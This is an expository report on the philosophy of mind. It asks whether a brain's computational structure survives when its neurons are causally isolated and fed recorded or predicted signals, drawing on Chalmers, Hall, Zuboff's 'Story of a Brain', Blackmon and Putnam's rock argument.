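# Whether a Brain's Computational Structure Survives When Its Neurons Are Causally Isolated

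## What a program requires of the neurons that run it

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. The system can be made of nerve cells, silicon or anything else, so long as its parts affect one another in the right way. The view took its modern form in the second half of the twentieth century, when philosophers began to compare minds with computers. A family of thought experiments tests this view. Someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons and fits each neuron with a device that supplies the signals its neighbours would have sent. Every neuron still fires (sends its electrical pulses) exactly when it would have before, but the neurons no longer act on one another. A functionalist then has to say whether the pattern that made the brain a mind is still there.

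Philosophers usually illustrate functionalism with pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a version it admits is simplistic, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A particular kind of nerve activity may fill this role in humans, but a Martian with silicon insides would also be in pain if something else filled it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses mousetraps as a comparison, since anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, however it is built.

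A state's role includes its relations to other states as well as to the outside world. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so stimuli and responses alone could not define the belief. The connections inside the head therefore matter to a functionalist, whereas a theory based only on a person's inputs and outputs could ignore them.

Hilary Putnam, the chief founder of the computational version of the view, started from Turing machines, idealised computers whose behaviour follows from a finite table of rules. Each rule has the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O". A state is defined only by its place in the table, and Putnam thought mental states might be like that. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *The Mind as Neural Software?* that this comparison alone did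 not lead Putnam to a computational theory of mind. In 1960 Putnam held back because the mind might not be a causally closed system, and he did not identify mental states with the states of a (probabilistic) Turing machine until 1967. Piccinini defines computational functionalism as functionalism plus computationalism, the claim that the brain's functional organisation is computational. Either part can be true without the other. In the rest of this report, computational functionalism means the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, including consciousness.

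A program is abstract and a brain is physical, so this view needs an account of what it is for a physical system to run, or "implement", a program. Much of the later debate starts from the account David Chalmers gives in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). On his account, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. To check this, one pairs the system's physical states with the program's formal states. For every step in the program's table from one state to another, being in the physical counterpart of the first state must reliably cause the system to enter the counterpart of the second.

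Chalmers thinks a single label for the whole system's state is too coarse for anything like a brain. He instead uses combinatorial-state automata, which are abstract machines whose total state is a list of component states. A rule for each component specifies how its next value depends on the whole list and on the input. Each item in the list must correspond to a separate element of the physical system, most naturally a distinct region. If the elements are neurons, the rules describe which neurons make which others fire.

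### A circuit of three neurons

Take three neurons, A, B and C. Outside input drives A and B, one sensor each. A and B both have links to C, and C fires one step later only if both of them fired. Writing 1 for firing and 0 for silence, with x and y for the two inputs, the whole program is:

A(t+1) = x(t)

B(t+1) = y(t)

C(t+1) = A(t) × B(t)

The list [A, B, C] can take eight values, and the two inputs can take four, so the full table has 32 lines.

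In one run of the circuit, all three neurons begin silent and both sensors are on for a moment. The state goes from [0, 0, 0] to [1, 1, 0], and then, with the sensors off again, to [0, 0, 1]. This sequence of states is the trace of the run, and it uses two lines of the table. The other thirty lines describe what the circuit would have done from other states and inputs. The trace and these unused lines together make up the circuit's computational structure, which some writers call its subjunctive structure. Chalmers's definition requires a system to satisfy every line of the table, including the lines that never come up. He has a good reason to be this strict, because without some such requirement a rock would count as a computer.

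During this run somebody records what C does. Afterwards they cut the links from A and B to C and attach an electrode that plays the recording back into C, so that C fires at the same moment as before. If the sensors come on as they did the first time, the trace is identical, and the altered circuit behaves differently from the original only when the input changes.

| A and B | C one step later, links intact | C one step later, links cut and recording playing | Same? |
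|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire (the recorded run) | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| Only A fires | Silent | Fires | No |
| Only B fires | Silent | Fires | No |
| Neither fires | Silent | Fires | No |

The two circuits agree on the run that actually took place and differ on the other three. When the recording delivers its pulse, C behaves correctly on eight lines of the full table and incorrectly on twenty-four. Changing which of C's physical states count as "fires" and "silent" cannot fix this, because C does the same thing in all four cases and its rule requires it to vary.

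The cut circuit still implements some computation. Chalmers accepts that every physical system does, even if only a trivial one with a single state. A neuron that fires at a set time regardless of what A and B are doing satisfies a rule, but a different one from the original. An observer who saw only the recorded run could not tell which rule governed the neuron.

### Production and dependence

When we say that A and B cause C to fire in the intact circuit but not in the cut one, "cause" could mean either of two relations, and the difference matters in several of the cases in this debate. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, calls them dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Production is harder to define, and Hall introduces it using everyday language: an event produces another when it helps to generate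 it or bring it about.

Production and dependence usually go together, but in Hall's best-known examples each occurs without the other. In one, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In the opposite case, Suzy is a pilot on a bombing mission and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, because it would not have happened if he had missed. But his shot does not produce the bombing, because the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and nothing passes from it to her plane or her bombs.

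Hall argues that production and dependence obey different principles. Production runs through an unbroken chain of events in space and time, and the chain itself and the laws of nature determine whether it is productive, regardless of what else is nearby. Dependence can change with the surroundings. If a second rock-thrower is added next to Suzy, the shattering may stop depending on her throw, even though her throw and the flight of her rock need not have changed in any way that matters. Hall treats the exact grouping of these principles as a working hypothesis. The analysis of causation also remains unsettled. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main accounts and concludes that none gives a complete reduction, though some identify useful concepts of cause. The distinction is enough for the cases here, even without a finished theory of either relation.

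In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell draws a similar distinction between "production causes", the physical events that drive other events, and "dependence causes", the standing properties of the system that explain why a burst of activity has the effects it does. A central dependence cause, for him, is the wiring between neurons, which sets the conditions under which a neuron will fire. The match with Hall's distinction is only approximate, because Hall's dependence relates events. In the same discussion, the philosopher Aliya Rumana doubts that both should be called causes. She would call the wiring a potentiality, which explains how a performance is possible, and the firing an actuality. In her terms, cutting the links to C removes a potentiality but leaves every firing unchanged, so the dispute is about whether a mind needs that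 potentiality.

In the intact A-B-C circuit, when A and B both fire, C's firing has both relations to each of them. They produce it, and C would have been silent if either of them had been. Once the links are cut and the recording is playing, neither relation holds. The electrode produces C's firing, and C would have fired whatever A and B had done. The recording exists because A and B fired on the earlier occasion, so a productive chain still leads from that earlier firing, through the recording, to C's firing now, but the present firing of A and B has no part in that chain.

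Dependence in Hall's sense also differs from computational structure. Suppose C had needed only one signal instead of two. On a run where A and B both fired, C's firing would not have depended on either one, since the other would have sufficed. Yet every line of the table, adjusted for this change, would still have held. Chalmers similarly holds that the conditionals that matter for implementation have the form "if the system were in this state, it would go to that one," not "if the system had not been in this state, it would not have reached that one."

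### Stand-ins and replacement parts

The electrode in the example is a stand-in, a device that supplies a neuron with the signals, or the firing, that its severed connections would have produced. Three kinds appear in the literature. A recorded stand-in plays back a fixed recording regardless of what else happens. A predicting stand-in uses the outside input to calculate what the missing neighbours would have sent, without any contact with them. A correcting stand-in intervenes only when the neuron's activity departs from a recording, and forces it back to match. This third kind needs the original connections in place, because they produce the activity it leaves unchanged, but it belongs with the others because it too can determine what a neuron does regardless of its neighbours.

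Correcting stand-ins closely resemble the voltage clamp, a standard laboratory amplifier that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects the current needed to close the gap. *Does neural computation feel like something?*, a simulation study published in 2025, uses the clamp in this way under the name "feedback replay" and contrasts it with feedforward replay, which overwrites each neuron.

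All of these differ from a replacement part. Chalmers uses the term "causal topology" for the abstract pattern of interaction among a system's parts. He says this pattern is preserved when a neuron is swapped for a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is also preserved when the links are swapped for others that keep the same dependencies, as an engineer might replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A chip in C's place still receives signals from A and B and still responds to them. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) draws the same contrast between its own thought experiment and an older one by Zenon Pylyshyn. Pylyshyn replaced neurons with microchips but kept the causal interactions between the parts, whereas the 2022 replay keeps the neurons and removes those interactions. Accepting Pylyshyn's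 chips therefore doesn't commit a functionalist to any view about recordings.

For the three-neuron circuit the options compare as follows.

| What happens at C | What produces C's firing on the recorded run | Input patterns on which C does what the original did |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron, links intact | A and B | 4 of 4 |
| Chip in place of C, links kept | A and B | 4 of 4 |
| Recorded stand-in | The recording | 1 of 4 |
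| Predicting stand-in | The device, working from the outside input | 4 of 4, provided nobody stimulates A or B directly |
| Correcting stand-in, links in place | A and B | 1 of 4 |

The trace of the recorded run is the same in every row. The recorded stand-in is the easiest for a functionalist to reject, because it loses both the original production and most of the original pattern of responses. The other two are harder to reject because each keeps one of these and loses the other. With the predicting stand-in, C responds correctly to every outside input, but A and B contribute nothing to its firing. With the correcting stand-in, A and B alone make C fire on the recorded run, but C would have fired even if they had not. Hall gives a similar example, which he credits to Stephen Yablo. Billy's rock carries a computer that will steer it into a bottle if Suzy's throw goes even slightly astray,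 but her throw is good and no steering is needed. Hall has no doubt that her throw still breaks the bottle.

### Two questions about the same brain

If a second system goes through the same trace as one run of a brain, but with stand-ins acting on its neurons, does it have the computational structure that the functionalist said a mind depends on?

If the computational structure includes what would have happened on other inputs, cutting the links seems to destroy it, as it did on twenty-four of the thirty-two lines in the small circuit. The functionalist must then hold that what is going on in a mind now depends partly on unused lines of the table, such as how the neurons would have responded to a light that nobody switched on. If the structure does not include what would have happened on other inputs, the trace alone must suffice. In that case the links between the neurons were never essential,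 a recording will do as well as a working brain, and it is hard to say what was functionalist about the view. A middle position might require actual production among the neurons and drop the unused lines, which would accept the correcting stand-in and reject the predicting one. But a program's table lists which states lead to which, not production in Hall's sense, so this position would add a condition to the computation.

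None of this yet settles whether the second system is conscious. Chalmers divides mental properties into psychological ones, such as learning and belief, which are defined by their causal role, and phenomenal ones, which concern how an experience feels. If the causal organisation survives, so do the psychological properties, more or less by definition. He thinks the phenomenal ones need a separate argument, and he offers one based on gradually replacing neurons. Other philosophers, including David Lewis and David Armstrong, think causal roles define experiences as well. Harnad (2012), by contrast, holds in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition without implementing it, and that even a correct account of that structure would leave the hard, perhaps insoluble, problem of how and why anybody feels anything.

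So a person can consistently answer yes to one question and no to the other. Someone who thinks that the firing of neurons itself causes consciousness, the working hypothesis Gidon and colleagues set out to test, can agree that the computation is gone and still expect the experience to continue. Someone with Harnad's view could grant that a computation had survived perfectly and deny that computation was ever enough for feeling.

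Computational functionalism also leaves open whether a mind ends when its computation stops. The view holds that the right computation is sufficient for a mind, but some other computation might also be sufficient. Functionalism in general does give a necessary condition, since it holds that a creature can be in pain only if it has a state that plays the role of pain. But more than one program might fill that role. To conclude that a brain no longer feels anything because it no longer runs its old program, a functionalist has to show that whatever the brain is running now fails to fill the role.

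## Zuboff's divided brain

Arnold Zuboff's comic short story *The Story of a Brain* contains an early version of the recorded stand-in. Zuboff, a philosopher, published it in 1981 in *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. He takes a brain apart one condition at a time. The first changes would trouble few functionalists, but by the end of the story every possible experience is already occurring in the heads of bystanders.

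### The bath, the wires and the radio

A rich young man who loves life learns that his whole body is rotting, apart from his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and attach an electrode machine that can induce any pattern of neural firing. They study paid subjects to learn how brains respond to very pleasant situations, then induce the same firing in their friend. In one session, he experiences the view through a hole in a frozen pond. The scientists accept what they call the neural theory of experience, on which a person's brain activity determines whether they have an experience and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but think the project can go ahead either way.

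So far the man has lost only his body and surroundings. Whether his brain keeps its computational structure depends on what the electrodes do, which Zuboff leaves vague. If they stimulate only the nerves that came in from the eyes, ears and skin, the neurons further in still drive one another as they did in the skull. *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990) sets up a bodiless brain this way. If the electrodes fire every neuron directly, they have replaced the neurons' effects on one another since the first day. The plot favours the first reading. A drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres, and one of the scientists, Fred, complains that impulses can no longer cross the gap, which they would not need to do if the machine fired every neuron itself.

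Another scientist, Bert, suggests running a tiny wire from each severed neuron to its old partner in the other hemisphere. His colleague Cassander objects that the group already treats the body and the pond as dispensable because it can produce the neural activity without them. Now it is treating the closeness of the two hemispheres the same way, he says, when closeness might be essential to having a whole-brain experience, a requirement called the condition of proximity. The others give two answers, which they repeat at every later stage. They say that the hemispheres could not detect that wires connected them, and that if somebody attached a mouth, the man would say how much fun he was having.

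A functionalist can accept the wires because they carry whatever impulses the neurons send, including ones nobody planned, so each half still depends on the other in the same ways as before. The scientists stop because they worry that the wires could garble the pattern, since impulses now take slightly longer to cross between the halves, while impulses inside each half travel at their usual speed.

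The three-neuron circuit shows how that could happen. C was to fire one step after A and B both fired. Put A on the far side of the split, so that its signal arrives a step late, and the rule for C changes from

C(t+1) = A(t) × B(t)

to

C(t+1) = A(t−1) × B(t).

When both sensors flash together, C no longer fires, because B's signal is gone by the time A's arrives. A delay of that size therefore changes the computation. Someone then proposes connecting the hemispheres by radio. An "impulse cartridge" on the exposed face of each hemisphere would pick up outgoing impulses, and the cartridge opposite would deliver them. He believes that radio waves take no time to travel, but his colleagues correct him and drop the radio as well.

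Wires and radio are the last arrangements in the story that preserve the brain's computational structure, and the scientists abandon them because of a delay that engineers could have made negligible. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, which cites Zuboff's story, points out that nerve signals are much slower than electrical or optical ones, so a long cable could keep pace with a short nerve. A radio signal crosses ten kilometres in about a thirtieth of a millisecond.

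### The impulse programmer

Bert next proposes keeping the cartridges and discarding the radio transmitters. An "impulse programmer" attached to each cartridge would play a prepared series of the same impulses that the radio would have delivered. No signal has to travel between the two halves, so the timing can be perfect and the halves can be kept in laboratories on opposite sides of town. Cassander protests that the group has now given up actual causal connection, since impulses in one half no longer help cause the firing in the other.

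These programmers replay recorded signals in place of live ones from the other half. The trace of neural firing is exactly what it would have been without the cut, but the brain loses part of its computational structure for the first time. Rules that relate neurons across the gap no longer hold, though those within each half do. If a neuron in the left half fired out of turn, its neighbours in that half would respond as usual, but the right half would carry on with its programme.

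The next proposal is to stop running the halves at the same time. One laboratory could play its half of an experience on one day and the other could play the rest on another day, since neither half could be affected by when the other ran. This would drop what Cassander calls the condition of synchronization. The proposal would not have worked while wires or radio connected the halves, because impulses crossed in both directions throughout an experience. What each half did next depended on what the other had just sent, so neither could have finished before the other began.

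Dropping synchronization also destroys the trace, because the two halves no longer go through any sequence of states together. Someone who thinks the trace is enough for consciousness could accept the programmers but would have to object to this step.

The group also stops keeping the hemispheres facing each other, which Cassander calls topology. (This is spatial arrangement, not Chalmers's "causal topology", which survives the move as long as the connections still work.)

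### One neuron to a bath

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part, so the scientists' successors have kept dividing the brain to make room for them. Each neuron now has its own bath, an impulse cartridge attached to both ends, and a human attendant. The attendants again fire their neurons with the correct timing, in the order an intact brain would have followed, although their predecessors had decided that order did not matter between the halves. Zuboff suggests that ignoring the order might have made the art of programming absurd.

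Two attendants, both named Spoilar, undermine the project. The first has replaced his worn neuron with a fresh one of the same kind, as everybody does, which drops the condition of neural identity. When another man's bath breaks just before a scheduled firing, Spoilar offers to lend him his own neuron. If a replacement will do, and if location is irrelevant, the neuron can fire for both men without leaving its bath. By the same reasoning, one neuron of each type could fire repeatedly in place of all the others of that type. Since a neuron could not register that it was repeating itself, or the order of the firings, one firing of each type would be enough. Neurons in ordinary heads already supply those firings, so Spoilar asks what everybody is doing there.

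The other Spoilar likes stringing neurons into chains. He finds that his neuron can fire as part of a chain and a programmed experience at the same time, so he ridicules the condition of neural context, the idea that it matters what else a neuron is connected to. One night vandals kill many of the neurons near him. He notices that the attendant beside each bath has a head in which perhaps millions of neurons of each sort are firing at any moment, so all the firing that the next experience requires is already happening.

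To see what becomes of the computational structure, suppose that at each stage one neuron fires when it was not supposed to.

| Arrangement | Condition dropped | What responds to the stray firing | Computational structure of the man's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain in a bath, stimulated through its sensory nerves | Body and surroundings | The neuron's usual neighbours | Intact |
| Halves joined by wires or radio | Proximity | Its usual neighbours in both halves | Intact if the delay is negligible |
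| Programmed cartridges between the halves | Causal connection | Its neighbours in the same half | Kept within each half, lost between them |
| Halves run on different days | Synchronization | Its neighbours in the same half | No further loss, but the whole-brain trace has gone |
| Halves no longer facing each other | Topology | Its neighbours in the same half | No further loss |
| One neuron to a bath, correct order restored | Causal connection within each half | Nothing | Lost, though the trace is back |
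| Worn neurons replaced | Neural identity | Nothing | Already lost |
| One neuron of each type fires once | Synchronization again, now for every neuron | Nothing | Lost, and the trace with it |
| Neurons firing in the attendants' heads | Neural context | The attendant's other neurons | The attendants' brains have theirs, the man has none |

In a connected brain, neural identity is harmless to drop, because a new neuron takes over the old one's connections and so does the same job. It seems the most harmless condition on the list to drop, since living cells replace their own material all the time. But in the baths a neuron only has to fire on schedule, so any neuron of the right type that happens to fire will serve. Both Spoilars rely on this. The first lets one neuron play many parts, and the second lets different neurons play the same part from one moment to the next. Neither could do so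 if a replacement had to respond to what the other neurons did.

### What a neuron could know

The scientists usually argue that a neuron responds to the same impulses in the same way, whether a wire or a programme supplies them. They conclude that the difference in source cannot show up in the parts of the brain that handle speech and thought, and so cannot affect the experience.

This is partly correct, since identical impulses have identical effects on a neuron, whatever their source. Blackmon builds a more careful argument on that fact. He imagines a "de-integrated brain" in which every neuron is isolated from the rest and takes its signals from a master computer. The computer receives no input and can be as simple as the cylinder of a music box. Blackmon distinguishes a pattern of activation, the states of the neurons over time, from a spread of activation, in which neurons pass signals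 to one another. The de-integrated brain has the pattern without the spread, like the light bulbs on a theatre marquee.

Blackmon considers the reply that consciousness requires spread, but finds it hard to accept because experience would then depend on facts that leave no physical mark on the neurons. He compares this to a woman in San Francisco who becomes a widow the moment her husband dies in New York, though nothing in her body changes. He adds a case in which the isolated neurons have never left the skull, and the computer removes the barriers between them at the same instant that it stops its own signals. If consciousness requires spread, the person wakes up at that moment, although no neuron has changed its state or behaviour. He allows that signals from different sources might always differ in some tiny physical way, but someone would then have to show why such a difference mattered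 to experience.

The scientists cannot dismiss the connections on the ground that single neurons are insensitive to them, because single neurons are also insensitive to the overall pattern of firing. A neuron in a healthy brain does not register what billions of others are doing, or even whether there are any others. If experience could depend only on what registers on individual neurons, it could not depend on the pattern, as the scientists need it to, and the neural theory of experience would be false.

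The question about computation is largely settled, since cutting the connections changes which program the brain runs, whatever any one neuron registers. For consciousness, Blackmon's waking case still poses some difficulty for functionalists. They can deny that it involves anything spooky, because removing the barriers changes which neurons can affect which, and that is a physical fact inside the head. Mental facts could supervene on facts of that kind, meaning that the mental facts could not differ unless those physical facts did. But functionalists still have to accept that someone could begin to feel something while every neuron carried on exactly as before. The person could not report the change, since a report would require different firing.

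### What the mouth would say

The other standard argument is that an attached mouth would report the experience. It would with wires or radio, and the man could also answer questions. With programmed cartridges, the mouth gives the right report only as long as the programmers planned for everything that happens.

A real experiment suggests what would go wrong. In One Self, Zuboff quotes the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux on patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. When an experimenter flashed the word "spoon" on the left side of a patient's visual field, only the right hemisphere received it. The left hemisphere controls speech, so the patient said he had seen nothing. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, then picked a spoon out of a set of hidden objects.

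Suppose this patient had Bert's cartridges, programmed for a session in which the word "spoon" appears. His left hemisphere would receive the impulses that an intact brain would have sent across, and he would say "spoon". If the experimenter flashes "fork" instead, his left hand should reach for a fork while he still says "spoon". If the experimenter then asks whether he is sure, he can understand the question and answer it, because the connections within his left hemisphere still work. His answer would be fluent but wrong about anything that only the right hemisphere had taken in, because the programme supplies all the impulses that the left hemisphere would normally receive from the right.

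When each neuron has its own bath, an unscripted question would have no effect. Even if someone connected a microphone to the neurons that deal with hearing, those neurons would pass nothing on, and the mouth would produce its next scheduled words. The attendants say the man would speak if they brought the neurons together and then attached a mouth. But that would restore the connections, so his report would be evidence only about a reassembled brain. Once each type of neuron fires only once, no mouth could speak, because a spoken word needs a sequence of commands to the muscles. At that stage, the first Spoilar has only the argument about what neurons can know.

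A functionalist should not have accepted what the mouth said as proof, because a correct speech on one occasion is only behaviour. Functionalism also has requirements for a system's internal states, and Block uses this to distinguish it from behaviourism in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Still, the wrong answer about the fork shows only that the computation has changed, not whether the man in the story enjoyed the pond while the programme ran and nobody asked him anything.

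### What the story reduces to absurdity

More worryingly, the first Spoilar argues that if one firing of each type of neuron is enough for every possible experience, then people would have the experience of dissecting a brain, or reading a physiology textbook, even if hardly anything existed apart from those few firings. Experiences like these convinced everyone that brains produce experience, but if the theory is true, they no longer count as evidence for it. The second Spoilar uses the same reasoning to conclude that his own thoughts might exist only as a scattered cloud of firings. Both say their conclusions follow unless Cassander was at least partly right.

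Zuboff's argument is a reductio of the scientists' assumption that only the firings matter and that any condition they can work around is inessential. It shows that nobody who accepted this assumption could have good grounds for it. It doesn't prove the assumption false, since a theory can undermine the evidence for it and still be true, and it doesn't challenge the broader claim that brains produce minds. Zuboff goes further than Blackmon, who reaches equally odd results about scattered neurons but declines to call them a reductio because they contain no contradiction, some truths may be absurd, and the alternatives may be worse.

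In their reflections printed after the story, Hofstadter and Dennett suggest several ways to resist its step-by-step argument. In one, a man claims to own a perfect marble copy of Michelangelo's *David*, but his visitors find a tall block of marble, which he says he has not unpacked yet. In the same way, the attendants' heads contain the young man's experience only if somebody first picks out the right neurons in the right order, and that selection supplies the structure. Hofstadter and Dennett also ask whether we could print the alphabet once and give up publishing books, and they mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's advice to learn the piano one note at a time, with a month on middle C and separate days for the rests. Both examples leave out the arrangement of the elements, which is what matters in a book or a piece of music.

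Their other main point is that somebody has to make the programmes on the cartridges. If strikes shut down the television stations and IBM posted out cartridges that fed realistic programmes straight into people's sets, making all those programmes without filming real events would be a gigantic task. Zuboff's impulse programmers face the same difficulty. To know what the left hemisphere would have sent, somebody has to record it or work it out, and working it out in enough detail may mean running much the same computation somewhere else.

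Hofstadter and Dennett call such points "glancing blows", which seems fair. The comparisons with books and music work against the first Spoilar, who throws away the order of the firings. They do not work against an arrangement that keeps every neuron in its original place and uses a programme to fire it on time, because this preserves the spatial and temporal order perfectly. The television example shows that inventing the impulses would be impossibly hard, but the editors allow that it may be possible in principle, and recording a brain first would avoid most of the difficulty. Much later, neuroscientists proposed a thought experiment that begins with such a recording.

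On the more selective functionalist reply, Cassander was wrong about proximity but right about causal connection. Distance is not part of a mental state's causal role, so wires and radio are acceptable if the signals arrive in time. Functionalism rejects the programmers because they remove part of that role. It does not require topology or neural identity to be preserved, as long as the moved or replaced neurons keep their connections. Working connections also ensure synchronization, so it needs no separate defence. On this view the slide stops at Bert's second invention, before either Spoilar can begin.

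The philosophers Robert Koons and Alexander Pruss argue that functionalism is plausible only if the connections between inputs, outputs and mental states are causal powers. In the programmed brain, the cartridge plays the same impulses whatever the other hemisphere does, so that hemisphere has no power over the neurons the cartridge feeds. If the program's rules were read as bare "if-then" statements, which count as true whenever the "if" part never happens, no rule would be broken, because the left hemisphere never sends an unscripted impulse. But Koons and Pruss point out that on this reading the moon would also count as a human-level mind, one that never receives any inputs.

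### Scattered neurons and their subjects

Zuboff later became a committed functionalist. *What Is a Mind?* contains a case that closely resembles the cartridges in his 1981 story, though it does not mention the story. He imagines replacing part of a brain with a hollow "shell" that sends random impulses into the surrounding nerves, and he considers the one trial among countless others in which the impulses happen to be exactly right.

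If the shell replaces only the visual cortex, Zuboff thinks visual experience stays the same, because the rest of the brain responds as usual and the person would say and do the same things. This closely resembles the scientists' argument about the mouth, which he now accepts within limits. If the shell replaces the whole brain, the body may behave perfectly by luck, but there is no mind, because nothing inside performs any mental function. If it replaces one hemisphere, the other still has experience, including of both sides of the visual field, but the shell has none. He is less sure about a shell that replaces exactly one complete function, but leans towards thinking it could still contribute to the experience.

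Applied to the story, this suggests that experience would be lost at a different, later point, when people cut the brain into pieces too small to perform a function. After Bert's programmers go in, each hemisphere is in the position of the one whose partner is a shell. It still performs its own functions, and it receives the right impulses from a source that does not respond to it. Each half should therefore have experience and seem to itself to be part of a normal whole. In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Zuboff says that a neuron which fires only for right angles contains nothing that has much to do with right angles, and that its internal activity may be almost indistinguishable from a good deal of other neural activity. He thinks such a firing gets its mental character from its effects elsewhere in the brain. A neuron alone in a bath has no such effects. The first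 Spoilar also starts from the similarity of neurons, and concludes that any of them will do.

Blackmon shows what follows if, instead, the pattern alone is enough. The neurons of a single mind could be spread from Mars to Venus, flying past one another. If a spare neuron somewhere fires in step with one of yours, two collections have the right pattern and share all but one neuron. With one double for each of ten neurons, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, overlapping collections, and each would have your experience. The master computer is unnecessary because, for a short enough period, many neurons in other heads will match yours by chance. If artificial devices count as well as neurons, there are even more collections. Blackmon calls the result a limited form of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. To avoid it, he tentatively proposes including the signals between neurons in whatever has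 the experience.

Zuboff's view in *One Self* implies that the number of collections would not matter. He thinks an experience is like a novel, which remains one novel however many copies exist, so two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience and a single subject. He goes on to argue that all conscious beings are the same subject. In his view, distance and time make no difference, so if a copy of your brain continued your experience a billion years from now, that would be what you experienced next.

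This does not support running the two hemispheres on different days, because Zuboff's example concerns a complete pattern that occurs again later. To show that swapping matter between brains changes nothing, he cuts two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* down the spine and exchanges the halves, and each rebuilt copy still has every word in order. The scattered neurons are more like loose letters from many different books. Zuboff would say that if they made up a thousand overlapping copies of one experience, the copies would share one subject, but that gives no reason to think the neurons make up even one copy.

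## A rock that passes through the right states

Zuboff's scientists assumed that nothing mattered except which neurons fired, which implied that a young man's experiences were already occurring in other people's heads. In 1988 Hilary Putnam, who had launched computational functionalism two decades earlier, reached a similar result from the theory of computation. He argued that if running a program only means passing through the right states in the right order, every ordinary object runs every program. Functionalists responded with a counterfactual requirement: a system runs a program only if it would also have done the right thing from states it never entered. Isolated neurons seem to fail this requirement, so it matters why functionalists adopted it and whether it is justified.

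### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The argument comes from an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*, though the idea is older. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir mentions a version from the 1970s that philosophers attribute to Ian Hinckfuss. In that version, a bucket of water in the sun would have the functional organisation of a human being if somebody sorted its states suitably.

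Putnam's version concerns finite-state automata, machines with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. He begins with machines that take no input. His main physical premise is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep altering it.

Suppose three neurons form a ring with no outside input. A drives B, B drives C and C drives A, each firing one step after the neuron before it. If only A fires at the start, a single pulse travels round the ring. Now suppose a rock sits on a windowsill from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the range of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on. Because the rock never repeats a state, the seven ranges do not overlap, and anyone can pair them with the states of the ring.

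| Minute beginning | State of the rock | State of [A, B, C] paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | [1, 0, 0] |
| 12:01 | s₂ | [0, 1, 0] |
| 12:02 | s₃ | [0, 0, 1] |
| 12:03 | s₄ | [1, 0, 0] |
| 12:04 | s₅ | [0, 1, 0] |
| 12:05 | s₆ | [0, 0, 1] |
| 12:06 | s₇ | [1, 0, 0] |

The last step is to define three broader states of the rock. The rock is in state p whenever it is in s₁, s₄ or s₇, in q whenever it is in s₂ or s₅, and in r whenever it is in s₃ or s₆. It then goes through p, q, r, p, q, r, p while the ring goes through the matching states. Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, but the same method works for any sequence, including the firing of every neuron in a brain for seven minutes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that someone who knew the pairing could in principle connect a monitor to the rock and display the program's output.

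John Searle gave a looser argument to the same effect in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. He claimed that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that a thing is a computer only relative to an observer who chooses to describe it as one.

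If running the right program is enough for a mind, this argument implies that a rock has one. Shagrir points out that a human brain would also run every other program, so it should have every possible mind at once. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies the argument to consciousness and concludes that a theory that does not distinguish conscious systems from rocks has failed to explain consciousness.

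### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects to how Putnam's argument treats the rule "if the system is in p, it goes into q". He does not rely on the more obvious complaint that p is only a list of unrelated states under one label, not a real state of the rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

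During those seven minutes, q did follow p each time. Chalmers thinks a program also requires that the system would go into q however it came to be in p. He calls this a strong conditional and compares it to a law of nature. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law of gravity.

The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it goes through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been slightly cooler and might have entered a state that isn't in the table. Putnam's proof that p determines q takes as given all the outside influences on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replies that this makes the result almost trivial.

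The rock also has no states that stand for the ring's other five states. One of these is [1, 1, 0], in which A and B are both firing. The ring would have gone from there to [0, 1, 1], but there is no fact about what the rock would have done. Putnam's construction reproduces a trace but not the rest of the computational structure, a distinction Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke. Chalmers adds that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system, because it could not have followed a different sequence.

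Putnam had already dismissed one appeal to counterfactuals, arguing that they depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers's conditionals avoid that worry because they cover all or nearly all circumstances, whether or not these resemble the actual ones.

### A clock and a dial

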